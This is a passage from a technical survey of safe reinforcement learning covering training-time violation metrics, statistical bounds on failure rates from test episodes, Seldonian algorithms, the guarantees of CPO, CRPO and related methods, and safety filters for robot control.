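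EMCC is divided by episode length, which helps when episodes end early. An agent learning to run may fall after a few steps, which leaves it little time to break the speed limit. Early in training on Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76.

Part of that difference may come from how EMCC handles batches. TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-LB only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value. A fairer comparison would use the same batch size for every method. The results also rest on three training runs per method.

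Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard. Heat damage builds up with exposure, so a long violation does more harm. If the hazard is a person in the robot's path, the first time step of contact may do most of the damage, so eight separate collisions could be worse than one prolonged collision.

### How much an agent violates its limit during training

Because the cost rate lets a safe second half of training cancel out an unsafe first half, Tomilin and colleagues added a measure called cumulative violation to CRAX:

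$$\text{cumulative violation}=\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_{0}^{T}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt .$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the measured average episode cost after $t$ training steps, $T$ is the length of training and $d$ is the cost limit. The result is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, as a fraction of the limit. With a limit of 25, a run that averages 50 in the first half of training and 0 in the second scores 0.5. A run that stays at 25 has the same cost rate but scores 0.

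Cumulative violation can also hide unsafe behavior. A run whose average cost stays at 37.5 throughout training scores 0.5, and so does a run whose average cost is 275 for a twentieth of training and within the limit the rest of the time. Costs below the limit add nothing to the score, however many unsafe steps they represent. Because $\hat C(t)$ is an average over episodes, an agent that followed the 90/10 policy throughout training would score 0.

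Tomilin and colleagues computed cumulative violation for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest version of each CRAX task, with ten training runs per method. On Humanoid Velocity, the speed-limit task, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit during training, although all four met it at the end. P3O's cumulative violation was above 1, so its excess cost, averaged over training, was larger than the limit. FOCOPS barely learned the task, so its compliance is little help in understanding how a successful learner could have stayed safe.

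PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated it. Its damped penalty weight is meant to achieve this, and final costs alone would not have shown the difference.

On two other tasks, no method exceeded the limit. But unconstrained PPO also ended within the limit there, so a score of zero isn't evidence that the safety methods worked. On the Push and Circle tasks, all four methods had noticeable violations. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

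Belouadah and colleagues measured how often agents exceeded the cost limit and how long they took to recover. They counted a violation for each epoch, a block of 20,000 steps, in which the average cost exceeded the limit. Their PPO-Lagrangian agents finished the Goal task at an average cost of 22.0 but had about 112 violations in the last 70 percent of training, which lasted about 350 epochs. They took about seven epochs on average to recover, compared with about three for CSPO.

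These counts leave out the first 30 percent of training. That is reasonable for studying whether a method settles down, but it can miss the most dangerous period. Eckel and colleagues found that EMCC generally fell during training for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which suggests that the longest violations came early.

Low cost during training does not guarantee a safe final policy either. On PointGoal1, Eckel and colleagues report a training cost rate of 0.01 for CPO, or about 10 per 1,000-step episode, but its final policies averaged 42.6 per episode, well over the limit of 25. The 42.6 is imprecise because it comes from only ten test episodes for each of three policies.

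### When violations during training matter

Many papers on safe reinforcement learning do not address violations during training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté RL does not address these violations, which they call a major problem for the field.

Many of these methods need so much experience that they can realistically be trained only in simulation. The humanoid in CRAX takes an action every 0.015 seconds, so 500 million training steps amount to about 87 days of continuous movement. A physical robot that kept falling or breaking its speed limit for that long would need constant supervision and repair.

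When an agent trains on a physical robot, the total number of violations matters more than the average. CPO had the lowest cost rate of the five methods that Eckel and colleagues tested on PointGoal1, but its rate of 0.01 per step still adds up to about 100,000 units of cost over ten million steps. If even a few of those units came from collisions with people, the harm would be unjustifiable however good the final policy was. The designer needs a count of each kind of accident from the first step of training, and probably a method with some information about the hazards built in, such as a safety filter.

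In simulation, the same violations may be acceptable if the agent learns faster. P3O had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight CRAX tasks, but it also learned faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of them. A designer who will deploy only the finished policy has no reason to count these violations against P3O, as long as that policy passes separate safety tests.

Violations in simulation can still matter if they shape what the agent learns. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents without any constraint for half of the training steps, then with a constrained method for the rest. On the hardest version of a walking task, this led to better policies than constrained training from the start, because the agents used more of their safety budget. On the hardest version of Reach, every constrained method except FOCOPS ended up over the limit.

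## How many safe episodes show that a policy is safe?

A finished policy that violates its constraints in one episode out of 200 has about a 61 percent chance of completing 100 test episodes without a violation. A test with no violations therefore doesn't rule out rare failures, but a short calculation gives the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that result.

### No failures in n episodes

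Let $p$ be the probability that the policy fails in a random episode. The tester decides beforehand what counts as a failure, for example a single step in a hazard zone or an episode cost above 25. If the episodes are independent, all $n$ of them are safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

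$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 safe episodes, the bound is about 3 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 safe episodes, and 10,000 lower it to 0.03 percent, or one failure in about 3,300 episodes.

The 95 percent means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will state one that is too low at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular policy's rate of unsafe episodes is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester knew about the policy before the test.

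The result supports the claim that a policy meets a chance constraint, which limits the share of episodes that fail, but it is weaker evidence about expected cost. In a task with 1,000 steps per episode, a failed episode could cost as much as 1,000. After 100 episodes with no cost, the bound still allows 2.95 percent of episodes to cost that much, which would give an average of 29.5. Without further assumptions, the 100 episodes therefore do not show that the policy meets the usual limit of 25.

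The formula also assumes that the test episodes come from the conditions the policy will face in use. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, 100 episodes from the same starting position give no more information than one.

### When some episodes fail

If $k$ of the $n$ episodes fail, the exact upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05 .$$

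The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. With $k=0$, only the term $(1-p)^n$ remains and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The table gives the bounds for a test of 1,000 episodes.

| Failures in 1,000 episodes | Measured failure rate | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

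A test that allows no failures needs 299 episodes to show a failure rate below 1 percent, while a test that allows one failure needs 473. The tester has to choose between these tests in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 299 safe episodes in a row from any policy that is sometimes safe.

### One safe policy or a reliable method?

Papers often use the same test to judge whether a particular trained policy is safe and whether the training method reliably produces safe policies. Running more episodes helps answer the first question, but answering the second requires more training runs, because each run gives only one example of what the method produces.

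If ten training runs all produce safe policies, the formula with $n=10$ gives an upper bound of 26 percent on the probability that the next run produces an unsafe one. Lowering the bound to 5 percent would take 59 runs without an unsafe policy, and 1 percent would take 299.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report an unusually large test of their method, PS2-RL, which passes every action through a safety filter. In one task, a vehicle has to stay in its lane. In the other, a simulated four-rotor drone flies a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. The reward encourages the agent to follow a path that leaves the safe region. The researchers trained each method with ten seeds and tested each final policy for 1,000 episodes. They counted an episode as safe only if it met the constraints at every step.

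PS2-RL had no violations in 10,000 episodes of either task. This result supports three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One particular policy rarely fails | 1,000 safe episodes | 0.3% of episodes |
| The ten policies rarely fail on average | 10,000 safe episodes, if independent | 0.03% of episodes |
| The next training run will also give a policy that passes the test | 10 successful runs | 26% of runs |

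The drone flies a loop in about 2.1 seconds, so a policy that failed on 0.3 percent of loops would hit the ceiling limit about every 12 minutes of continuous flight. One training run for the drone took about 12.75 hours on one graphics processor, so 59 runs would take about a month.

The results for other methods show why the two questions need separate answers. CPO's drone policies were safe in 70 percent of all episodes, but the worst policy was safe in none. A user who trains one policy with CPO might therefore get one that breaks the limit in every episode.

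A version of SAC with a large fixed penalty for violations also passed all 10,000 episodes of the lane task, although it has no safety guarantee. The lane test alone therefore could not distinguish it from PS2-RL, whose safety claim rests mainly on a theorem. On the drone task, the worst policy trained with the penalty method failed in two of 1,000 episodes, and the largest violation in the whole drone test was 4 millimetres.

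The number of independent observations can be smaller than the number of episodes. Yun and colleagues also tested the drone with two walls as well as the ceiling, again with ten seeds and no violations. All ten policies faced the same 1,000 starting states. If 0.3 percent of possible starting states are dangerous for every policy, a sample of 1,000 could miss them all, and testing ten policies on that same sample would not reveal them. The bound on the average failure rate is therefore 0.3 percent, the same as for 1,000 episodes.

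The ten policies in that experiment also shared one backup controller, which was trained in a separate first phase. The ten runs therefore tested whether the second phase is repeatable, but included only one example of the first. With $n=1$, the upper bound on the probability that another backup controller would lead to unsafe policies is 95 percent.

The drone's starting positions varied by only 10 centimetres around one point, and the simulator rejected any start from which the backup controller could not recover. The bounds don't cover a drone that a gust has pushed half a metre off course before the manoeuvre begins.

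### Testing many policies and reporting the best

The bound applies to a policy that the tester chose before seeing the test results. Suppose a researcher has 20 policies that each fail in 3 percent of episodes, and tests each one for 100 episodes. Each policy has a 4.8 percent chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least one of the 20 has a perfect record is

$$1-(1-0.048)^{20}\approx 62\ \text{percent}.$$

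If the researcher reports only that policy, readers will calculate an upper bound just below 3 percent. Such a bound should be too low at most one time in 20, but this selective reporting makes it too low more than half the time. The same problem arises when someone tests many checkpoints from one training run or keeps changing a method until its test shows no violations.

As with checkpoints, one remedy is to test the chosen policy again on new episodes. Yun and colleagues did this for PS2-RL. They chose one checkpoint per seed using ten episodes at a time, then ran the separate test of 1,000 episodes.

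Another remedy is to divide the permitted 5 percent error among the policies. With 20 policies, each gets 0.25 percent, and the bound after 100 safe episodes rises from 3 percent to 5.8 percent. Keeping it at 3 percent would take 197 safe episodes. This correction works only if the researcher reports how many policies they tested.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when even very rare failures matter. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which a policy does more harm than good if it fails more than once per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a higher failure rate would take about 300 million miles without a failure.

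Importance sampling can reduce the number of episodes needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use, then correcting for the difference. Suppose a drone starts very close to the ceiling in one episode out of 1,000 and fails in 10 percent of those episodes, but never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is one in 10,000, and a test of 10,000 random episodes has a 37 percent chance of finding no failures.

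A tester could instead start half of the episodes close to the ceiling. These starts would be 500 times more common than in normal use, so each failure that follows one would count as 1/500 of a failure. Out of 1,000 episodes, about 500 would start near the ceiling and about 50 of those would fail. The estimated failure rate would be (50 × 1/500) / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which is the correct rate.

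In this example, the tester already knows where the danger is. Adaptive stress testing looks for it automatically by training a second agent to choose disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, that make the policy fail. The second agent receives more reward for likely disturbances, which steers it away from failures that would occur only in very unlikely conditions.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses a learned predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the starting conditions, then concentrates its search on the starts with the highest predicted risk. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor also learns from data that weaker versions of the agent produced during training. In experiments on simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures with 198 times fewer samples than random testing in one case and 3,100 times fewer in the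 other.

A failure found by search is strong evidence that a policy is unsafe, because anyone with the simulator can replay the episode. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety, because the 3/n rule does not apply to episodes that were not chosen at random, and the predictor may miss failures that the weaker agents never had. For instance, a slow early agent may never have taken a corner fast enough to roll over.

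Researchers can test a method of searching for failures by running it on policies with known failures. If it finds nearly all of them, then finding none in a new policy is stronger evidence that the policy is safe, at least from failures of the same kind.

### Learning algorithms with a built-in safety test

Testing usually begins after training, and a researcher can ignore a bad result. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the test part of the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

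$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $a$ is the algorithm and $a(D)$ is the policy it returns. $g$ measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the amount is unacceptable. The probability is over the different data sets the algorithm could have received, so $\delta$ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy. This is a claim about the method, and ten training runs could support such a claim only weakly.

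The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a single candidate policy that should perform well and pass the safety test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate a high-confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

Because the data are separate, the choice of candidate does not bias the test. The third step must also be able to return no policy, because a small data set may not show that any new policy is safe. In many applications, the user then keeps the existing policy. Ozisik and Thomas (2020) point out in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that an algorithm would technically be safe if it always kept the existing policy. A useful evaluation therefore also reports how often the algorithm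 finds an improvement.

The safety test can evaluate a new policy without running it, by applying importance sampling to episodes recorded under the old policy. Each step has a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action divided by the probability that the old policy does. The episode's weight is the product of these ratios. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at every step of a three-step episode, the weight is 8.

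For weighted scores between 0 and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true average:

$$\mu\ \ge\ \bar{X}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 1,500 episodes, $\delta=0.05$ and $b=1$, the bound is about 0.03 below the measured average $\bar X$. If the weights can reach 8, the gap grows to about 0.25. The largest possible weight rises exponentially with episode length, so tasks with long episodes can need a lot of data before any candidate passes.

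Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose the insulin dose before each meal, and a new policy counted as unsafe if it increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned unsafe policies, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), had reported three to six months.

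The algorithm returned no unsafe policies in 200 trials, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on how often it returns one in this simulation. Some of these trials count as safe because the algorithm kept the old policy instead of returning a new one.

### What the guarantee assumes

In the diabetes experiment, $g$ compares the new policy's average outcome with the old policy's. A new policy can therefore pass the test while causing dangerous episodes, as it can with an expected-cost limit. The test also offers little protection if the old policy was already dangerous.

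The proof assumes that the recorded episodes are independent and that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. Some algorithms also rely on approximations, such as treating an average as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call these algorithms "quasi-Seldonian". The diabetes experiment uses one of them, so its $\delta$ is an approximate error rate.

The data must also be genuine. Ozisik and Thomas studied an attacker who adds false episodes to the safety data so that a policy worse than the old one passes. The best attack is to invent an episode with a perfect score and the largest possible importance weight. They started with 1,500 genuine episodes in both a diabetes simulation and a simple grid world. With ordinary importance sampling, 49 false episodes were enough to make the worse policy pass on average. With weighted importance sampling, which divides each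 weight by the sum of all the weights, one false episode was enough because its weight dominated the average.

Such errors can occur without an attacker. Ozisik and Thomas compare the 49 episodes to a morning of data from an incorrectly configured insulin pump. Their more robust algorithm, Panacea, caps the importance weights. A lower cap gives more protection but makes the algorithm keep the old policy more often. In the diabetes simulation with weighted importance sampling, a strict setting raised the number of false episodes needed from one to 65, but the loosest setting gave no protection. The user also has to know the maximum number of false episodes in the data.

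### Recent successors

For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same division of data, safety test and option of returning no solution. It treats "no solution found" as safe by definition, which is reasonable only if the developer has a safe alternative, such as not releasing the model.

A closely related method for robot control requires every episode to be safe and checks this in a simulator. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train a policy on a set of scenarios, then test it on new random ones. If the policy fails, they add the failing scenarios to the training set and try again. The algorithm stops when a policy passes, or returns no solution if the computing budget runs out first. When a policy passes, the algorithm certifies with 99 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of scenarios lead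 to a safety violation or a reward below a stated minimum.

Curcio and colleagues require enough safe episodes to keep the total error below 1 percent even after 200 tests on new scenarios. For a single policy, 459 safe episodes would support the certificate, but they require well over 1,000. A policy with a failure rate above 1 percent would pass 1,000 episodes less than 0.005 percent of the time. The stated 1 percent error applies to each test, so if the tests were only that strict, an algorithm that tested ten unsafe policies could have almost a 10 percent chance of accepting one.

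They also tested 25 public policies that other researchers had trained to run or walk using standard methods. Only six passed the safety part of the test, which required the simulated robot to avoid states such as having fallen over. Some of the other 19 may have failure rates of 1 percent or less, because a policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has about a 63 percent chance of failing a 1,000-episode test.

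SMC-ES produced certified policies for all the tasks in the paper, but it required a lot of computing time. The humanoid task took about 10,900 processor hours, compared with 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor for standard methods. Curcio and colleagues write that the resulting policy guarantees that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state", but under their certificate it could still fall in up to 1 percent of episodes.

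## What do the theorems behind safe training algorithms guarantee?

Tests give evidence only about the policies and conditions tried, but a theorem about a training algorithm can also cover untested policies, including every policy the agent uses while it learns, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. Most of these theorems bound how far expected cost can exceed its limit. The size of the allowed excess varies, and some bounds are so loose that they rule out nothing.

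### The update in Constrained Policy Optimization

Before each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) uses episodes from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict the cost of a policy it has never run. Achiam and colleagues base this prediction on the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the average future cost from that state under the current policy. If steering left leads to an expected future cost of 3 and the policy's average there is 2, steering left has a cost advantage of 1. The reward advantage $A(s,a)$ is defined the same way, with reward in place of cost.

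The new policy is the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

$J_C$ is the expected discounted cost, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The trust region is the set of policies with $\bar D$ at most $\delta$. The averages use actions from the new policy $\pi$ but states from the old one. If the current policy's $J_C$ is 20, the limit is 25 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.05, because the formula multiplies it by 100.

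This prediction would be exact if both policies visited the same states equally often. But a robot that drives slightly faster may reach places the old policy never reached, where the program has no data. The trust region is meant to keep the resulting error small.

### A bound larger than the largest possible cost

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

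Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, choosing the next action with the new policy changes the expected future cost by 0.1 in the most affected state.

The denominator is squared because two effects each contribute a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A small difference in actions can change which states the agent visits for the rest of the episode, and the resulting error adds up over the episode's discounted steps.

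With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so even a policy that is unsafe at every step satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$ in their experiments. With the same $\varepsilon$, the permitted excess would be about 563, compared with a largest possible discounted cost of 200.

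The bound is tighter when the two policies are more alike, because $\varepsilon$ then shrinks too. But $\varepsilon$ depends on the new policy and on its worst state, so the designer can't know it before the update.

The paper also derives a stricter update, which adds the possible error to the predicted cost before comparing it with the limit. If the first policy is safe, this update keeps every later policy safe, but its steps are tiny. For a policy with a predicted cost of 20 and a limit of 25, the example's values of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ would allow a KL divergence of about 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than 0.01. Achiam and colleagues chose the trust region instead so that the agent could take larger steps. In the abstract they claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but elsewhere they write that the method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training".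 The second description fits the stricter update, which they did not use.

### From the theorem to the program

The theorem assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to the update, but CPO's program approximates both. It estimates advantages from sampled episodes, using neural networks called critics that predict future reward and cost. For the more complex robots, one setting of this estimator made the program greatly overestimate how much policy changes would affect cost, which led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found a better setting by trying three values.

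To solve the update, the program replaces the reward and cost predictions with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It then shrinks the proposed step until the predicted cost is within the limit. This check uses the same estimated advantages as the update, so it cannot detect errors in them.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that the program finds no acceptable policy inside the trust region. It then takes a recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward. The bound does not cover recovery steps, because it applies only to solutions of the original update.

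The theorem also limits discounted cost, not the number of unsafe steps. Suppose a robot is safe for the first 140 steps of a 1,000-step episode and then stays in a hazard zone until the end. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted cost is about 24.5, which meets a limit of 25 even though the robot has taken 860 unsafe steps.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) presents related algorithms with a similarly qualified guarantee. The guarantee is that every policy during training is safe, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation", meaning errors from using neural networks in place of exact values. Like CPO, these algorithms have a backup update that reduces the constraint cost when such errors lead to a violation.

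### Why did CPO break the limit in Safety Gym?

In the experiments by Ray and colleagues, CPO's excess cost was more than half of PPO's. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which can permit far larger violations. Achiam (2021) reports in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that CPO appeared to keep its predicted cost within the limit while the real cost exceeded it. The fault is therefore probably in the prediction, not in the program that solves the update.

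The prediction can fail because the new policy visits different states or because the estimated advantages are wrong. The theorem bounds only the error from visiting different states. To separate the two errors, researchers could pause after an update, run many extra episodes to measure the advantages accurately, and see how much the total error shrinks.

The Safety Gym version of CPO left out a failure predictor, which had raised the cost of states from which the agent was likely to become unsafe soon. In the original experiments, this offset almost all of CPO's approximation error. But CPO nearly met the limit in those experiments even without the predictor, so leaving it out is a better explanation for small violations than for large ones.

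Small samples may have contributed. Each update for the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, while the original experiment with a point robot running in circles used more than 750 shorter episodes per update. However, the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym used equally small samples and mostly met the limit.

This may be because Lagrangian methods carry their penalty weight from one update to the next. If the measured cost stays at 40 with a limit of 25, the weight keeps rising, even if every predicted cost is too low. CPO calculates its weights from scratch at each update, so it can repeat the same error. Testing this explanation directly would require a version of CPO that stores its past errors.

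### Guarantees about the result of training

Researchers have proved that some Lagrangian methods converge to a policy that meets the limit. As Achiam points out, the proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may use many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. These theorems guarantee less about training than CPO's theorem does, yet Lagrangian methods met the limit more often in the benchmarks.

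*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) avoids multipliers by switching between increasing reward and reducing cost. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost. If the estimate is at most the limit plus a small tolerance, the algorithm stores the policy and takes a step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce cost. At the end, it returns a policy drawn at random from the stored ones.

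For problems with a finite number of states and actions, Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the excess cost of the returned policy, averaged over the random draw, are at most a constant times

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt{T}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $T$ is the number of iterations. Reducing this bound tenfold takes 100 times as many iterations. For the Lagrangian-type method that they use as a comparison, the bound on excess cost falls as $1/T^{1/4}$, so the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many.

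The guarantee on cost holds largely because the algorithm stores only policies whose estimated cost is close to the limit. Most of the difficulty in the proof is showing that these policies also earn enough reward. The theorem does not cover the policies the agent runs while over the limit, or the last policy if a user deploys it instead of drawing from the stored ones.

The bound can also be very loose. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound on the excess falls below 1 only after 400 million iterations. A second theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer, where the algorithm trains only the first set of weights. Its bound includes an additional error term that shrinks as $1/m^{1/8}$, where $m$ is the network's width, so halving that term requires a network 256 times as wide.

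Xu and colleagues tested CRPO using a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, a kind the theorem does not cover. On two simple balancing and swinging tasks with ten seeds each, CRPO kept its costs close to the limits, while the Lagrangian method fluctuated more. In CRAX, a later and larger comparison, CRPO met the limit in only 58 percent of settings.

### Guarantees for every policy the agent uses

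Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their method runs stays within the limit. The method draws many possible models of the robot's dynamics from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. It accepts a policy only if the policy meets a slightly stricter limit in every sampled model. The theorem requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real system.

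The number of samples this takes can be very large. Suppose a robot's state has two variables and, according to the theorem, each sample has at least a 1 in 22,000 chance of being close enough. Guaranteeing a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one such sample then takes about 66,000 samples. With four state variables and all else equal, that 1 in 22,000 is squared, and the number of samples rises to about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Success with fewer samples is evidence that the method works, but the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

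They also tested a version on a remote-controlled race car, using a set of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. The car's cost stayed within the limit during online learning in three runs. The proof does not cover this version, so the evidence for its safety comes from these runs.

The theorem behind PLS, by Wachi and colleagues, covers the phase after training on recorded data, when PLS searches for better target rewards and costs. To check a new pair of targets, PLS takes a cautious upper estimate of the cost of a pair it has already accepted and adds the largest possible change in cost between the two pairs. It accepts the new pair only if the total is within the limit.

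With 400 candidate pairs and a 5 percent chance of failure, the first estimate includes a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations. If the limit is 20 and the standard deviation is 2, the predicted cost must be below about 11. The allowance for the change between pairs would lower this threshold further, but the experiments set it to zero. The theory also shows only that PLS finds nearly the best targets for its policy, and a different policy might earn much more reward.

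*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents ProSh, a method that needs no model of the environment. ProSh gives the agent a budget of expected future cost and trains a backup critic to estimate the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the agent's choices would exceed the budget, ProSh mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the expected cost back within the budget. In one of the paper's examples, where the cost limit is 0.5, the best policy takes a costly action half of the time. A filter that blocks unsafe actions would never allow that action.

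If the budget is large enough for the critic to consider the starting state safe, ProSh's expected discounted cost is at most

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 permits an excess of 20. For a budget of 10 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the bound excludes nothing once the error reaches 0.45, and a critic that has barely started learning could easily be less accurate than that. A single badly estimated state is enough to loosen the bound, even if the agent rarely visits it.

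In experiments on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each, ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training on the two running tasks and after a short initial period on the two Circle tasks. On the Goal task with the Point robot, its average cost was below the limit, but the paper still counts it as unsafe.

The table compares these guarantees, all of which concern expected cost.

| Method | Policies covered | Permitted cost | Main conditions |
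|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | The policy after each solved update | The limit plus an excess that is often very large | Exact advantages and an exact solution |
| CRPO | A random choice from the stored policies | The limit plus an excess that shrinks with training | Accurate cost estimates and many iterations |
| Vignola and colleagues' method | Every policy during training and the final one, with high probability | The limit | A suitable prior model, a safe first policy and enough samples |
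| PLS | Every policy it runs while tuning its targets, with high probability | The limit | A safe first pair of targets and an accurate statistical model |
| ProSh | Every policy during training | The budget plus an excess that depends on the critic | A small critic error in every state |

The hard guarantees of some safety filters are stronger than any of these, because they rule out individual unsafe states.

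### Can a loose theorem still be useful?

Achiam and colleagues argue that their bound is useful because it explains why the trust region works. Earlier bounds depended on the largest difference between two policies in any state, which is hard to measure when there are many states. Theirs uses the average difference over the states the agent visits, which the program can estimate from its episodes. Researchers had already been limiting this average without a proof that it was the right quantity to limit. The bound also explains why large updates, which can ruin a neural network policy's performance, can make its cost unpredictable too.

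A designer can follow this reasoning without relying on the bound's numerical value. In the original experiments, CPO kept its cost close to the limit on all five combinations of robot and task, while a Lagrangian method sometimes exceeded the limit during training. These results support the design on those tasks, but they did not carry over to the harder tasks in Safety Gym.

Vignola and colleagues tested the idea behind their theorem more directly by comparing their method with a version that checks safety only in the average model. On two simulated balancing tasks, the full method stayed within the limit throughout training, while the simpler version broke it on both. This is good evidence that checking many possible models helps, even with too few samples for the formal guarantee to apply.

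Researchers also use ideas other than theorems to design safe training algorithms. After Safety Gym, Achiam worked on the PID version of the Lagrangian method, which came from control engineering rather than from a bound on expected cost.

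## Can checking every action before it is taken guarantee safety?

The theorems about training algorithms mostly bound expected cost, so individual episodes can still be unsafe. A safety filter can prevent unsafe states altogether, even before the agent has learned anything, as long as its check and the model the check relies on are correct.

### How the check works

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the filter can verify action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. To exclude states from which failure is already unavoidable, it tests whether the next state lies in a control-invariant set $\mathcal{C}$, where some action always keeps the system inside the set:

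$$\varphi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every state that could follow lies in } \mathcal{C}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Safety follows by induction. The system starts in $\mathcal{C}$, so at least one action passes the check. The filter allows only actions that pass, so the next state is also in $\mathcal{C}$, and the same argument applies there. Since $\mathcal{C}$ contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

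Suppose a car drives towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/(2\times 5)$ to stop, so $\mathcal{C}$ contains every combination of speed and distance $x$ for which

$$\frac{v^2}{2\times 5}\le x .$$

At 20 m from the wall, the car may drive at up to $\sqrt{200}$ m/s, or about 14.1 m/s. Full braking always keeps it in the set, because its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount.

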